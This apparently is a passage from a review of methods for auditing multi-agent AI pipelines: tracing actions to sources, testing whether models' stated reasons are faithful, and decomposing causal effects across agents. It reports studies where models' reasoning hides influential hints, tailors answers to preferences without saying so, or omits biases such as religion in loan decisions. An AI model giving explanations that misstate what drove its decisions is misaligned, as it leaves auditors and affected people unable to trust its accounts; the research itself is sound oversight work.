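One backward pass gives the gradients for all words at once, so each small model needs two forward passes and one backward pass. The methods that remove or reveal text needed 41 to 64 forward passes on the same data. The full system runs three small models. If they all rank the same passage first, the system accepts that passage as the source. Otherwise, a model with 4 billion parameters chooses among their top three candidates.

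To test the method, Liu and colleagues built A3Bench, which has 1,396 questions about what agents did in simulated customer service, office work and similar tasks. The questions cover four relations between an action and the history: the policy behind the action, the origin of a value used in it, the earlier failure that led to it, and the source of unsafe behaviour. Each question has one labelled source, which GPT-5.6 proposed and people checked. Reviewers flagged 17.6% of the questions because another source also seemed plausible, then agreed on a label for each.

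On 1,041 questions kept for testing, the system found the source 64.5% of the time. The best of the commercial models that Liu and colleagues prompted directly, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reached 60.4%. The 95% confidence intervals overlap (61.2% to 67.8% and 57.3% to 63.6%), and the comparison did not include the newest commercial models. Without the flagged questions, the scores were 70.4% and 67.9%, and Claude came out slightly ahead when each of the four relations counted equally. The overall figures hide much larger differences:

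| Question about the action | Liu and colleagues' system | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Which policy was behind it? | 85.9% | 54.3% |
| Where did a value in it come from? | 36.5% | 67.7% |
| Which earlier failure led to it? | 41.6% | 22.2% |
| What led to the unsafe behaviour? | 94.8% | 98.8% |

The system did worst at identifying where a value came from, which is the question closest to input attribution. In 73% of its errors on this question, it chose a later copy instead of the original. In one run, a customer asked an agent to look up her new address in her order history. The tool returned an order with the ZIP code 77242, and the agent used that code first to change another order and then to update her account. The system identified the change to the other order as the source of the code.

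This mistake is likely in pipelines because agents repeat and summarise what earlier agents wrote. A system that tends to pick later copies would trace a creatinine value to the laboratory agent's summary instead of the laboratory record the auditor wanted. Using the larger model for every decision and giving it more candidates raised accuracy on these questions to 51.5%, still well below Claude's. For an exact value, searching the trace for its first appearance would have found the right order. This search fails once an agent has rounded the value, converted it or replaced it with a word like "high".

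The system's ranking of sources depends on the question. When Liu and colleagues kept the run and the action fixed but asked about a different relation, the average reciprocal rank of the original source fell from 0.67 to 0.36. This measure is 1 if the source always comes first and 1/2 if it always comes second.

A3Bench also tests the gain through one of its baselines, PrefixDelta, which scores each step by how much the log-probability of the action changes when that step is added to the preceding history. Liu and colleagues' appendix confirms that this is the piece-by-piece scoring from *The Why Behind the Action*. PrefixDelta ranked the source first (Hit@1) for 26%, 7% and 0.1% of questions on the three small models, compared with 45%, 34% and 32% for leave-one-out. On the model where it did worst, it still ranked the source among the top three for 42% of questions.

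This test differs somewhat from how the method's designers used it. PrefixDelta ran on small stand-ins for the acting model, and it produced one ranking per action even though the labels depended on the question. But leave-one-out had the same two handicaps and still did better. Together with the Huawei results, this makes it risky to look only inside the piece with the highest gain. Looking inside several pieces would help, though even the top five did not include the source for 39% to 51% of the questions. The Hit@1 of 0.94 for sentences is not the accuracy of the whole two-level method.

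### Matching the output to its sources by similarity

*LMLineage* (Hou, Geng and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that runs beside the agent, receives a copy of everything the agent reads and writes, and looks for the input passage that most resembles each sentence of the output. It doesn't need the language model's probabilities or gradients.

For each output sentence, the system searches every input document for the stretch of text that matches best. The search compares the embeddings of individual words:

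$$\text{score}(w) = \Bigl(\frac{1}{|s|}\sum_{t \in s}\,\max_{u \in w} \cos(t,u)\Bigr)\sqrt{|w|}.$$

The system pairs each word $t$ of the sentence $s$ with the most similar word $u$ in the stretch $w$, then multiplies the average similarity by the square root of the stretch's length. It then compares the whole sentence with the best stretch from each document and takes the most similar one as the source. It reports this similarity as a confidence and assigns the remainder to the model's own knowledge. For one sentence from a real session, it attributed 72% to the user's prompt and 28% to the model.

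Comparing the output with only one stretch of each document keeps long documents from matching best by chance. If the system instead compared the output with every input sentence, a web page with thousands of sentences would nearly always contain a closer match than a prompt with two or three. Hou and colleagues tested that version and found it was only 41% to 57% accurate.

The task was to decide whether each sentence came from the user's prompt, a web page or the model itself. The test used ten Chinese questions that required web pages. The researchers had labelled the 71 sentences of one model's answers with help from a language model. Three other models then answered the same questions, and the researchers scored those answers against the original labels. Accuracy was 66% to 79% with one stretch per document, but some errors may come from differences between the answers.

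When the researchers joined the cases into sessions of 3 to 40 turns, accuracy was 55% to 63%. The calculation took about a second per turn on one graphics processor. On an ordinary processor, a large job with 70 output sentences and 41 documents took 168 seconds.

They also used the system to detect when an agent had stopped using a document, so that software could shorten the document. In ten artificial sessions with a change of topic, it never flagged a document that was still in use, but it detected only 30% of the abandoned ones. A question and the document that answers it naturally share many words, and in seven of the ten sessions the system had attributed the answers to the user's question from the start and had never detected that the agent was using the document.

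Matching text by similarity can also miss the reason for a recommendation. "Stop the ibuprofen" resembles the entry for ibuprofen in the drug list but not "creatinine 240 µmol/L", although the creatinine may be the reason for stopping. Cao found that embeddings also often fail to separate a statement from its negation, so a passage that contradicts the output can look like its source. LMLineage is better suited to tracing the facts in a long report to their sources than to finding the reason for a short recommendation.

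### A source is not necessarily a cause

Hou and colleagues motivate their system by asking which input sentences caused which output sentences, but similarity cannot answer that question. A source is a place in the history where information appeared before the agent used it. A cause is something without which the output would have been different, or at least less likely. For example, a loan agent might refuse an applicant and cite her debt of £18,000, a figure that the trace shows came from a credit report. If the agent would have refused her anyway because of a missed payment, the report is the source of the figure but not the cause of the refusal.

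*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, distinguishes support, causation and derivation, in which a message copies or rewrites a passage. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also distinguished the first two. Reading two texts can establish support, but a log shows only that an agent produced a message, not that the outcome would have been different without it.

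A cited document can support a statement even if the model did not rely on that document. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) examines this problem in language models that answer from retrieved documents. A model may already have an answer from its training and then cite a document that happens to agree. In the paper's experiment, up to 57% of citations were unfaithful, meaning that the model did not rely on the cited document. The same concern applies to the rationales that agents write about their own decisions.

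Liu and colleagues define a source by what is visible in the history, and state that their results do not establish causal mechanisms inside the acting model. For runs by an open model, Qwen3.5-9B, they could compare small stand-in models with the acting model itself. Stand-ins that reproduced its actions less well sometimes ranked the labelled sources better than the acting model did. If the labels recorded what had influenced the acting model, we would expect its own gradients to be the best guide to them. Gradients are an imperfect measure of causes, so this result is not conclusive, but it suggests that the method finds connections in the text that any competent reader could find.

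*Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023) makes the related point that sources corroborating an output remain valid if a different model produces the same text, so they cannot be used to learn anything specific about the model that wrote it.

Qian and colleagues' scores come closer to identifying causes, because in their experiments the same kind of model produced the actions and supplied the probabilities. The scores measure how the model responds when part of the recorded text is removed. The agents do not write new messages in response, so the scores cannot show how the rest of the run would have gone.

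Tracing also can't find a passage that gives the reason for a recommendation when the reason is that something was missing. If a bank's pipeline refuses a loan because nobody supplied proof of income, no sentence in the record is the reason for the refusal, even though every sentence may be accurate.

### Why an audit may need the source anyway

Many audit questions are about where information came from and whether the agent was allowed to use it. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) defines auditing as reconstructing behaviour from trustworthy evidence. If a creatinine value in a recommendation came from another patient's file, the hospital has to correct the error even if the value didn't change the recommendation. A bank that must base refusals on a current credit report needs to show which report the agent read, and a re-run with altered inputs would not show that.

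Tracing a recommendation requires an intact record, but the company that stores the record may be the one under audit. Wang and colleagues reviewed descriptions of tracing systems and found none that reported protecting records against later changes. Such protection need not add much delay. In Nian and colleagues' tests, checking each action before it ran and keeping a tamper-evident record added a median of 8.3 milliseconds.

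None of this establishes whether the missed payment caused the applicant to be refused the loan. The trace, like a smaller stand-in model, can still help screen the factors before anyone runs the pipeline again. A method based on similarity might discard the creatinine and keep the ibuprofen, but an auditor can check for this by replacing all the discarded factors together in one more version of the case. If the recommendation changes, the shortlist has left out something that affects it.

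## Asking the agents for their reasons

The simplest way to find out whether a missed payment led to a loan refusal is to ask the loan agent. Most language models will explain an answer on request, and many write out their reasoning before they answer.

Asking an agent for its reasons takes one extra message, whereas leave-one-out took 869 runs in the earlier example. It also works with closed commercial models. The reply is in ordinary language, and the reader can ask a follow-up question.

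A written reason can also express logic that a list of scores leaves out. In the kidney example, a full re-run gave scores of 1/6 for creatinine, 1/6 for urine output and 2/3 for the drug. A pipeline that added up these amounts to get the probability of stopping the drug would have the same scores, but it would often stop the drug for patients with healthy kidneys, which the real pipeline never does. A written reason can distinguish the two pipelines by stating that the drug is dangerous if the kidneys are impaired, and that either laboratory finding is enough to show that they are.

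Developers already rely on such reasons. In the anti-money-laundering pipeline that Chaughule and colleagues audited, a language model writes the justifications. *Towards Responsible and Explainable AI Agents with Consensus-Driven Reasoning* (2025) proposes sending the same prompt to several models and keeping all their answers, so a reader can see where they disagree. *Beyond Ranking Accuracy* (2026), by Cao, Dombe and colleagues at Walmart, suggests that a conventional model should choose which groceries to recommend and a language model should tell the customer why.

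### Explanations as a guide to behaviour

The best evidence for stated reasons comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They gave 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, short descriptions of cases such as a possible heart patient. Each model answered yes or no and explained its answer. Other models then predicted, with and without the explanation, how the first model would answer a similar case that differed in one or two features. If an explanation reveals how a model decides, it should improve these predictions.

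The measure is the share of prediction errors that the explanation removes. If $A_0$ is the accuracy without the explanation and $A_1$ the accuracy with it, the gain is

$$\frac{A_1 - A_0}{1 - A_0}.$$

An explanation that raises accuracy from 70% to 80% therefore has a gain of about 33%. Over 7,000 pairs of cases, the models' gains ranged from 11% to 37%.

Any plausible explanation might help a little, whoever wrote it, so Mayne and colleagues swapped in explanations from models of other families that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations did better by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, which suggests that they contain some information other models lack. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) reports that explanations also made human participants more accurate, although the size of the effect depended on how the researchers altered the cases.

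Still, most of the errors remained. Random variation in the answers explains only part of this. For two models, Mayne and colleagues estimated that a perfect predictor would have achieved gains of 78% and 91%, but the actual gains were about 35%. Depending on the model, 5% to 15% of explanations misled all five predictors. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, on the principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women were swapped, it chose to swerve.

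A bank could use such explanations to learn how its loan agent tends to decide, but they are weaker evidence of why a particular applicant was refused. Asking for an explanation can also affect the decision. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) cites evidence that it can make answers less accurate. The paper adds that explanations vary between runs, so one run is not enough to tell whether they are faithful.

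### Influences that the reasoning leaves out

One way to look for missing reasons is to plant a hint that changes the answer and check whether the model mentions it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested 12 open-weight reasoning models this way. Anyone can download these models, and they write out their thinking before answering. They answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint, then again with hints towards a wrong answer. One hint attributed the wrong answer to a Stanford professor, and another claimed that the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation.

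In 10,276 runs, a written hint moved a model to the wrong answer. According to a judge model, the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 70% of these runs, and the rate ranged from 40% to 90% across models. It was 54% when the hint was attributed to a professor and 36% when the hint was a supposed earlier answer.

These rates depend heavily on the set-up. Young found 75% for DeepSeek-R1, while Chen, Benton and colleagues had found 39%. He suggests that his more explicit hints and broader definition of acknowledgement explain part of the difference.

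Where the acknowledgement appears matters more for pipelines. A keyword search found the hint in about 88% of the models' thinking but only 29% of their final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. If an agent passes on only its answer, the next agent receives no sign of the hint, even though the earlier agent's thinking mentioned it. (A keyword search is crude, so the figures are approximate.)

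Agents in a pipeline get most of their information from tools or other agents, not from the user. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested whether this makes a difference. They asked 15 open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, about matters such as a county's vote on resettling refugees. They also gave the models text that revealed the user's leanings, placing the same text either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call.

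When an answer followed the user's preference, the researchers checked whether the model's reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer. In all 15 models, the reasoning recorded this decision less often when information about the preference came from a tool than when it came from a user message. The share of answers that followed the preference without a recorded decision was 3 to 21 percentage points higher for tools. Models also recorded the decision less often when they had to infer the preference from raw emails or browsing history than when a summary stated it.

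A simple remedy is to instruct the model to name the source of every relevant piece of information and explain how it shaped the answer. Gema and colleagues found that this narrowed the gap between how open models were about information from tools and from user messages in seven models, and widened it in four. In four of the seven where it narrowed, the main reason was that the models became less open about material in the user's message. The experiment concerned opinions and scripted tool calls, so the same rates may not apply to laboratory values.

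*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) studied decisions closer to those of a bank. Seven models decided on loans, job applications and university admissions. A separate model proposed attributes that might matter and wrote two versions of each application, one with the attribute and one without. The researchers looked for attributes that changed the approval rate but that the seven models cited in their reasoning in at most 30% of responses where the two versions led to different decisions.

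Gemma 3 27B approved loan applications written in a formal tone 4.4 percentage points more often. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 points more often. In one pair of applications that differed only in a sentence about religion, Claude treated the same debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem in one and as outweighed by good credit in the other.

Together, the 2,500 pairs of applications show that religion had an influence. In this one pair, each version ran only once, so chance could explain the difference. To check the method, Arcuschin and colleagues instructed a model to secretly favour certain attributes, and they detected 85% of these biases.

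In Mayne and colleagues' income-prediction task, changes in education and occupation made misleading explanations more likely, while changes in race, sex and age did not. Looking only for factors that a bank might want to hide would therefore be a mistake.

### Good reasons for a purchase

A language model can also cite a sensible reason that played no part in its answer. The Walmart experiment illustrates the difference. Cao and colleagues gave language models a card listing 28 features of a customer's history with one product, such as how often she buys it and how long ago she last did. The models estimated how likely she was to buy it in her next order, named exactly three features as the basis for the estimate, and wrote a short explanation.

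The researchers also trained two conventional models on the same features: XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, and a neural network. They replaced the three cited features with typical values and measured how much worse the trained models ranked the products. For comparison, they repeated the test with three features chosen at random, three chosen with TreeSHAP (which calculates Shapley values for tree models), and three chosen with integrated gradients (which uses a neural network's gradients).

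The table shows the fall in NDCG@5, a score for the top five products that is highest when the ones the customer later bought come first. A larger fall means the chosen features had more effect on the trained model's ranking.

| Data, trained model | Random | TreeSHAP | Integrated gradients | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o | GPT-4o with percentiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instacart, XGBoost | −0.007 | 0.039 | 0.036 | 0.012 | 0.046 | 0.023 |
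| Instacart, neural network | −0.006 | 0.038 | 0.033 | −0.010 | 0.025 | 0.014 |
| Dunnhumby, XGBoost | 0.007 | 0.084 | 0.112 | −0.015 | −0.032 | 0.012 |
| Dunnhumby, neural network | 0.001 | 0.156 | 0.152 | 0.038 | 0.018 | 0.013 |
| Company data, XGBoost | 0.019 | 0.126 | 0.147 | 0.074 | 0.059 | 0.102 |
| Company data, neural network | 0.026 | 0.084 | 0.092 | 0.013 | 0.024 | 0.081 |

The language models usually chose better than chance but worse than the attribution methods. On the Dunnhumby data, XGBoost ranked products slightly better without the features that GPT-4o and Gemini had cited. The last column shows results with revised instructions and a version of the card that also stated how high each value was relative to others. These changes improved GPT-4o's choices on all 18 measures for the company's data, but on only 7 for Instacart and 8 for Dunnhumby. Each data set had only 100 test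 customers, so small differences could be due to chance.

The models accurately described the features they had chosen. In 3,599 Instacart explanations, 99.6% of the numbers matched the card. An editor checking the text against the data would find few errors, even where the cited features had little to do with what customers bought.

However, Cao and colleagues did not test whether changing the card would change the language model's estimate. Their experiment shows whether a cited feature was a good reason to expect a purchase, but not whether the language model used that feature in its estimate. In the system they propose, the trained model chooses the products, so the explanation should cite the features that influenced that model. TreeSHAP or integrated gradients can identify those features, and Cao and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed template might present them just as well as a language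 model would.

### Repeating supplied reasons

Such a system would pass one model's SHAP values to a language model in the next stage, which creates another problem. Dasula, Desikan and Srivastava (2026) studied this problem in *LLM Doesn't Know What It Doesn't Know*, using hospital records from the MIMIC-IV database. They trained XGBoost to predict acute kidney injury and compared it with Qwen 2.5 7B, a small language model, on 300 admissions. For each patient, Qwen predicted whether injury would occur, stated its confidence and listed the five most important features.

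The researchers tried four prompts. The first contained only the patient's data. The others added XGBoost's five most important features for that patient with their SHAP scores, four worked examples with known outcomes, or both. The overlap in the table is the number of features on both models' lists divided by the number on at least one list.

| Added to the patient's data | Accuracy | Overlap with XGBoost's features | Same top feature | Stated confidence |
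|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 49.0% | 0.145 | 2.3% | 0.856 |
| SHAP features | 52.0% | 0.658 | 37.7% | 0.856 |
| Worked examples | 68.3% | 0.204 | 1.0% | 0.937 |
| Both | 75.3% | 0.741 | 82.0% | 0.939 |

Given only the SHAP features, Qwen produced a list that shared about four features in five with XGBoost's, up from about one in five. Its accuracy rose by three percentage points, or nine patients. Dasula and colleagues call this "shallow adoption" because the model repeated the supplied reasons but barely changed its predictions.

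With no additions, Qwen did not correctly identify a single patient with kidney injury, and its scores are consistent with predicting "no injury" for everyone. It still listed five important features for each patient. If it gave every patient the same answer, none of those features made its answer differ between patients.

Worked examples had the opposite effect to the SHAP features, raising accuracy by 19 points while hardly changing the cited features. With both additions, accuracy reached 75.3%, still below XGBoost's 82.3%. Dasula and colleagues acknowledge that part of the improvement may come from a leak, since a list of features that raise or lower the risk hints at XGBoost's own prediction.

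Overlap with XGBoost does not measure faithfulness, because Qwen could have used different features from XGBoost and reported them accurately. To show that Qwen used a feature it cited, the researchers would need to change that feature and run Qwen again. They also tested only one small model on one task, which can't show how larger models behave, and they did not let Qwen reason in writing before it answered. But the experiment does show that an agent's explanation can come to resemble a correct attribution without a matching change in its decisions.

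### What never reached the last agent

Even a complete and sincere account from the final agent can include only the information that agent received. In the kidney pipeline, the final agent receives "kidney impaired" and "risky drug". It can accurately give both as its reasons, but it can't cite the creatinine or the urine output because it never received them.

*When Do Multi-Agent Systems Help?* (2026) describes a case from WorkBench, the set of office tasks mentioned earlier. The instruction was to check a condition and, if it held, create a task with a deadline of "next Friday". The current date was Thursday 30 November 2023, and the correct deadline was 8 December. The first agent, which ran on Qwen3.5-27B, worked out the deadline as 1 December and passed only that date to the second agent, which created the task. If asked why it chose 1 December, the second agent could only have pointed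 to the first agent's message.

Rules can disappear in the same way. In *Facts Without Rules* (2026), an earlier agent passes on a fact but drops the marker specifying who may see it, and a later agent discloses the fact. The later agent acts correctly on the information it has, so its reasons would not reveal the fault.

A pipeline can lose information at several points. *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (2026) lists tool results that the software cuts before the model reads them, older messages that the software deletes, and findings that never reach the agent writing the verdict. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) measured what six models lost over chains of handoffs. Most of the loss came from summarising earlier summaries, and it disappeared when each agent wrote its summary from the original record.

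An obvious approach is to have every agent state its reasons and have the software join the statements. The laboratory agent would report that it wrote "kidney impaired" because of the creatinine and the urine output, and the final agent would report that it relied on that message. A reader could then trace the recommendation back to the laboratory values. The software should keep the statements word for word to avoid another round of summaries.

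Asking the agents for their reasons would fill some of the gaps, but each statement has to be right. If three agents each had a 70% chance of naming the factor that mattered, independently, all three would do so in only 34% of cases. The laboratory agent also can't tell how much its message counted later. An agent that overlooked the second page of a loan application won't list that page among its omissions.

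Direct tests of joined statements are hard to find. *From Features to Actions* (2026) notes that developers rarely build checks with altered inputs into complete agent workflows. The closest experiment is *TriEx* (2026), which audits the reasons language models give for their moves in games against one another. In poker, it compares each explanation with the player's action and the calculated odds. Explanations that contradicted these or left out important beliefs became much more common once shared cards were on the table. But *TriEx* audits each decision separately, and an explanation can agree with the odds even if the reasons it gives did not determine the move.

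Mayne and colleagues' method could test this more directly. Other models would predict the pipeline's recommendation for slightly altered patients, first with only the last agent's explanation and then with all the agents' statements. If the second set of predictions was no more accurate, joining the statements would have added no useful information about how the pipeline decides.

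## What counts as a factor's effect once an agent has rewritten it

Suppose an auditor replaces a high creatinine value with a normal one. She can then rerun every agent, or keep the messages from the original run and rerun only the final agent. The recommendation may reverse in the first test and stay the same in the second, even if she runs both correctly, because the tests measure different effects. This difference explains many of the disagreements between the approaches described so far.

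### Total, direct and mediated effects

The total effect of a factor is the change in the output when the factor changes and every later agent runs again, as in a full re-run. The direct effect is the change in the output when the factor changes but the other agents' recorded messages stay the same, as in a frozen replay. Measuring the effect through a message, which statisticians call a mediated or indirect effect, requires a third test, in which the tester keeps the factor as it was and replaces the message with the one the agent would have written without the factor.

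Take a pipeline in which a loan agent reads an applicant's credit report and a colleague agent's summary of it. Let $x$ be 1 if the report contains a missed payment and 0 if not, and let $L$ be 1 if the summary mentions one. The summary always repeats what the report contains, so $L = x$. The probability that the pipeline recommends a refusal is

$$0.1 + 0.5L + 0.2x.$$

The probability is 0.8 with the missed payment and 0.1 without it, when both terms disappear, so the total effect is 0.7. If the tester deletes the missed payment from the report but keeps the recorded summary, the probability falls to 0.6, so the direct effect is 0.2. If she keeps the report but replaces the summary with one that omits the missed payment, the probability falls to 0.3, so the effect through the message is 0.5.

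One auditor could therefore correctly report that the missed payment raised the probability of refusal by 70 percentage points, while another could correctly report an increase of 20. Methods that remove passages from a stored history, like those of Qian and colleagues, cannot measure the total effect. Passing attributions back stage by stage assigns both the 0.2 and the 0.5 to the missed payment, which recovers the total effect in this simple case.

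*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; first published in 2001) defines these effects for systems of any form. Pearl notes that experiments on people can rarely measure them, because a researcher would need to observe the same patient both with and without the treatment. Pipelines are easier to study because the tester can run the summarising agent on both versions of the credit report and give the loan agent whichever summary the test requires.

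### When the parts do not add up

In the example above, the direct effect and the effect through the message add up to the total effect because the formula only adds terms. Now suppose the loan agent is much more likely to refuse when the report and the summary agree:

| | Summary mentions a missed payment | Summary does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Report contains a missed payment** | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| **Report does not** | 0.3 | 0.1 |

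The total effect is still $0.8 - 0.1 = 0.7$. Deleting the missed payment from the report alone lowers the probability by 0.5, and deleting it from the summary alone lowers it by 0.6, for a sum of 1.1. If we instead start with an applicant without a missed payment, adding one to the report alone raises the probability by 0.1, and adding one to the summary alone raises it by 0.2, for a sum of 0.3.

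The parts add up to the total only if one is measured from the actual case and the other from the baseline. *Decomposition of Total Effect with the Notion of Natural Counterfactual Interaction Effect* (2020) describes both ways of doing this. In the loan example, one way gives 0.5 for the report and 0.2 for the summary, while the other gives 0.1 for the report and 0.6 for the summary, so the choice between them changes which document ranks as more influential.

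Pearl gives an extreme example of a patient who takes aspirin only when she is on a certain treatment, because the treatment gives her headaches. The treatment works only in combination with aspirin. It therefore has no direct effect if we hold her aspirin at zero, the amount she takes without the treatment, but it does have one if we hold her aspirin at an ordinary dose. So "the direct effect" means little until we state the values at which the other variables are held.

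A third option is to report the combined effect separately. *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* describes a method by the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele that divides a total effect into the parts due to the indirect route (mediation) only, interaction only, both and neither. With a baseline summary that mentions no missed payment, the effect in the loan example is 0.1 from the report alone, 0.2 from the summary alone and 0.4 that appears only when both mention the missed payment. The remaining part, interaction without mediation, is zero. Averaging the two splits gives the documents' Shapley values, 0.3 for the report and 0.4 for the summary, but hides that more than half of the effect requires both.

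### The kidney findings with the messages frozen

The final agent in the kidney pipeline reads only "kidney impaired" and "risky drug". If those messages are frozen, nothing in the patient's record can affect the recommendation:

| Change | Frozen replay | Full re-run |
|---|---|---|
| Normal creatinine | Stop the drug | Stop the drug |
| Normal urine output | Stop the drug | Stop the drug |
| Both findings normal | Stop the drug | Continue |
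| No risky drug | Stop the drug | Continue |

Deleting the message "kidney impaired" reverses the recommendation, so the message has an effect of 1. But changing only one of the two findings behind it has no effect, even in a full re-run, because the other finding still produces the message. An auditor has to change both findings together to trace the message back to them.

### What agents do to a factor

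The laboratory agent merged two findings, either of which was enough. Merging can have the opposite result when both findings are needed. Suppose an audit agent gives a company two points for late accounts and three for missing invoices, and reports "high priority" at four points or more. A company with both problems has five points. Fixing either problem removes the message, so each has a total effect of 1 on the message, and the two effects add up to 2. A later agent receives the same message whether the company had five points or ten, so it cannot determine how close the case was to the threshold.

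When a summary leaves out findings, a factor can affect the recommendation for reasons unrelated to its meaning. Suppose a medical summary has room for three findings. A patient has raised creatinine, but the summary omits it because her dangerously low blood sugar and two other urgent findings take up the space. The final agent then recommends continuing a drug that is risky for the kidneys. If her blood sugar had been normal, the creatinine would have been included and the agent would have recommended stopping the drug. Re-running the whole pipeline with normal blood sugar correctly shows that the low blood sugar led to the advice to continue, even though no agent considered how blood sugar related to the drug.

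The creatinine has a total effect of zero, because the summary leaves it out whether it is raised or normal. Adding it to the recorded summary and rerunning the final agent would reverse the advice. That test measures how the omission changed the advice, which a score for the creatinine cannot show. Longer chains may produce more such omissions, since *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* found that summaries of summaries lose information.

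A paraphrase can keep a fact but change its strength. Suppose a laboratory result justifies "possible kidney injury", but an agent passes it on as "likely kidney injury". The final agent recommends stopping the drug in 10% of runs without any kidney message, 30% with "possible" and 70% with "likely". The result's total effect is 60 percentage points, but it would have been 20 with accurate wording. The other 40 points require both the result and the exaggeration. An attribution to input factors assigns all 60 to the laboratory result, so a doctor who read it would not learn that an agent had overstated the finding. Rerunning the final agent with the accurate wording would show the effect of the overstatement.

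If one fact arrives by two routes, each route can mask the other's effect, as the two kidney findings do. Suppose the loan agent refuses with probability 0.8 if either the report or the summary mentions a missed payment, and 0.1 if neither does. The total effect is 0.7, but deleting the missed payment from only one document changes nothing. Shapley Flow would divide the 0.7 between the routes.

A fact can also count twice if it reaches the model through both a report and a summary of that report, because the model might treat the summary as independent confirmation. One can test for this by stating in the summary that it is based on the report and checking whether the probability of refusal falls.

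Agents also add information from their training. An agent that summarises a loan application might read that the applicant is a roofer and write that roofers often lose income in winter, which none of the documents mention. A full re-run with a different occupation removes that sentence, so the occupation gets credit for the sentence's effect. The model's learned association between roofing and lost winter income gets no score, because it stays the same in every run. The attribution to "occupation" can look reasonable even if that association is wrong. Deleting the sentence from the summary and running the loan agent again measures how much the association affected the recommendation.

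The hardest case is an agent that detects missing data and tries to replace it. Suppose a tester deletes the creatinine value from the patient's record, but the laboratory agent finds the same value in the hospital database and writes "kidney impaired" as before. Creatinine then seems to have no effect because the tester removed only one copy of it. If the agent instead finds an old, normal value, the output reflects the effects of both the deletion and the search.

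A frozen replay does not help here because the original agent had no reason to search, so the record contains no search result to replay. If the tester replaces the value with a normal one instead of deleting it, she has to make the same replacement in every source the agents can reach. Switching off the search tool would keep the path the same, but the test would then measure a pipeline that can't look for missing data. If the purpose is to learn how the pipeline handles incomplete records, the result should include the effects of the search.

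### Effects that spread through several agents

Deciding what to freeze is harder when agents act in turn over many steps and respond to each other. In *Agent-Specific Effects*, Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2023) consider an AI that recommends treatments for a patient with sepsis and a clinician who can override it. Suppose we want to know how much of the effect of one AI recommendation passes through the clinician. The problem with freezing all the AI's later recommendations is that the clinician would then be responding to an AI that no longer responds to anything.

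The solution uses three versions of the run. The first is the original. In the second, the recommendation changes and everyone responds freely. The third keeps the original recommendation and the AI's original later actions, but uses the clinician's actions from the second version. The difference in outcome between the third version and the original is the effect that passes through the clinician.

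Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, build on this to divide the whole effect of an action. Let $a_0$ be the actual action, $a$ the alternative, and $R_a$ the actions that all agents would take afterwards if the action had been $a$. Write $Y(a, R_a)$ for the expected outcome. In simplified notation, their formula is

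$$Y(a,R_a)-Y(a_0,R_{a_0}) = \bigl[Y(a_0,R_a)-Y(a_0,R_{a_0})\bigr] + \bigl[Y(a,R_a)-Y(a_0,R_a)\bigr].$$

The left side is the total effect. The first bracket is the part that passes through the agents' later actions, and the second is the part that passes through the patient's condition, or more generally the environment. Both terms in the second bracket use the agents' new actions, the same choice that made the two parts of the loan example add up.

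In one simulated run, treatment failed. Triantafyllou and colleagues estimate that it would have had an 82% chance of success if the clinician had overridden the AI at step 10 and given vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) instead of mechanical ventilation. Of this 82-percentage-point effect, 37.4 points pass through what the AI and the clinician would have done afterwards and 44.6 through the patient's condition.

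Shapley values then divide the agents' part of the effect among them. The clinician could be expected to foresee how the treatment would affect the patient, but perhaps not how an unfamiliar AI would respond. In that case, the clinician would receive 73.5% of the blame. The other 26.5% passes through the AI's responses.

The method calculates how much knowing the chance outcome at each step would improve a prediction of the patient's part of the effect. In the example, nearly all of that part comes from the patient's state at step 13. Across 437 alternative actions, a few states usually accounted for most of the environment's share.

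A second experiment shows why the simple split fails. A planner based on a Llama 2 language model instructs two software actors to carry coloured objects through a grid. Coloured cells have penalties, which are much lower if the object matches the cell's colour. In the original run, an actor carries a pink object through pink cells. When the researchers make it pick up a green object, the planner sends it through green cells, so the colours still match. Changing only the object or only the route would create a mismatch, so the two effects measured separately do not add up to the total effect.

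The planner gets a score of zero in this experiment, even though it issued the new instruction. Only the actor's movements affect the penalties, so the actor gets the agents' entire share of the effect. Applied unchanged to the kidney pipeline, the method would give all the credit to the final agent, because only that agent's output determines the recommendation. The decomposition is useful when several agents act on a shared environment, such as a patient. For a chain of messages, the method would have to score the messages as well as the actions.

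### Replaying chance events

These calculations concern what would have happened in one particular run if an action had changed but the random influences had stayed the same. Running the pipeline again is not enough, because random events could turn out differently. The method treats each random event as a fixed function of its causes and a hidden noise value. It works out which noise values fit the recorded run, changes the action, and recalculates everything that follows using the same values.

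Different models of the noise can fit the same data. Suppose a pipeline refuses an applicant in 80% of runs with a missed payment and 60% without it, and that it refused her in the actual run, which included the missed payment. Imagine 100 equally likely settings of the noise, of which 80 lead to refusal with the missed payment and 60 without it. The two groups share between 40 and 60 settings. The probability that the pipeline would have refused her without the missed payment, given the same noise, is therefore between 50% and 75%, and more runs cannot narrow that range.

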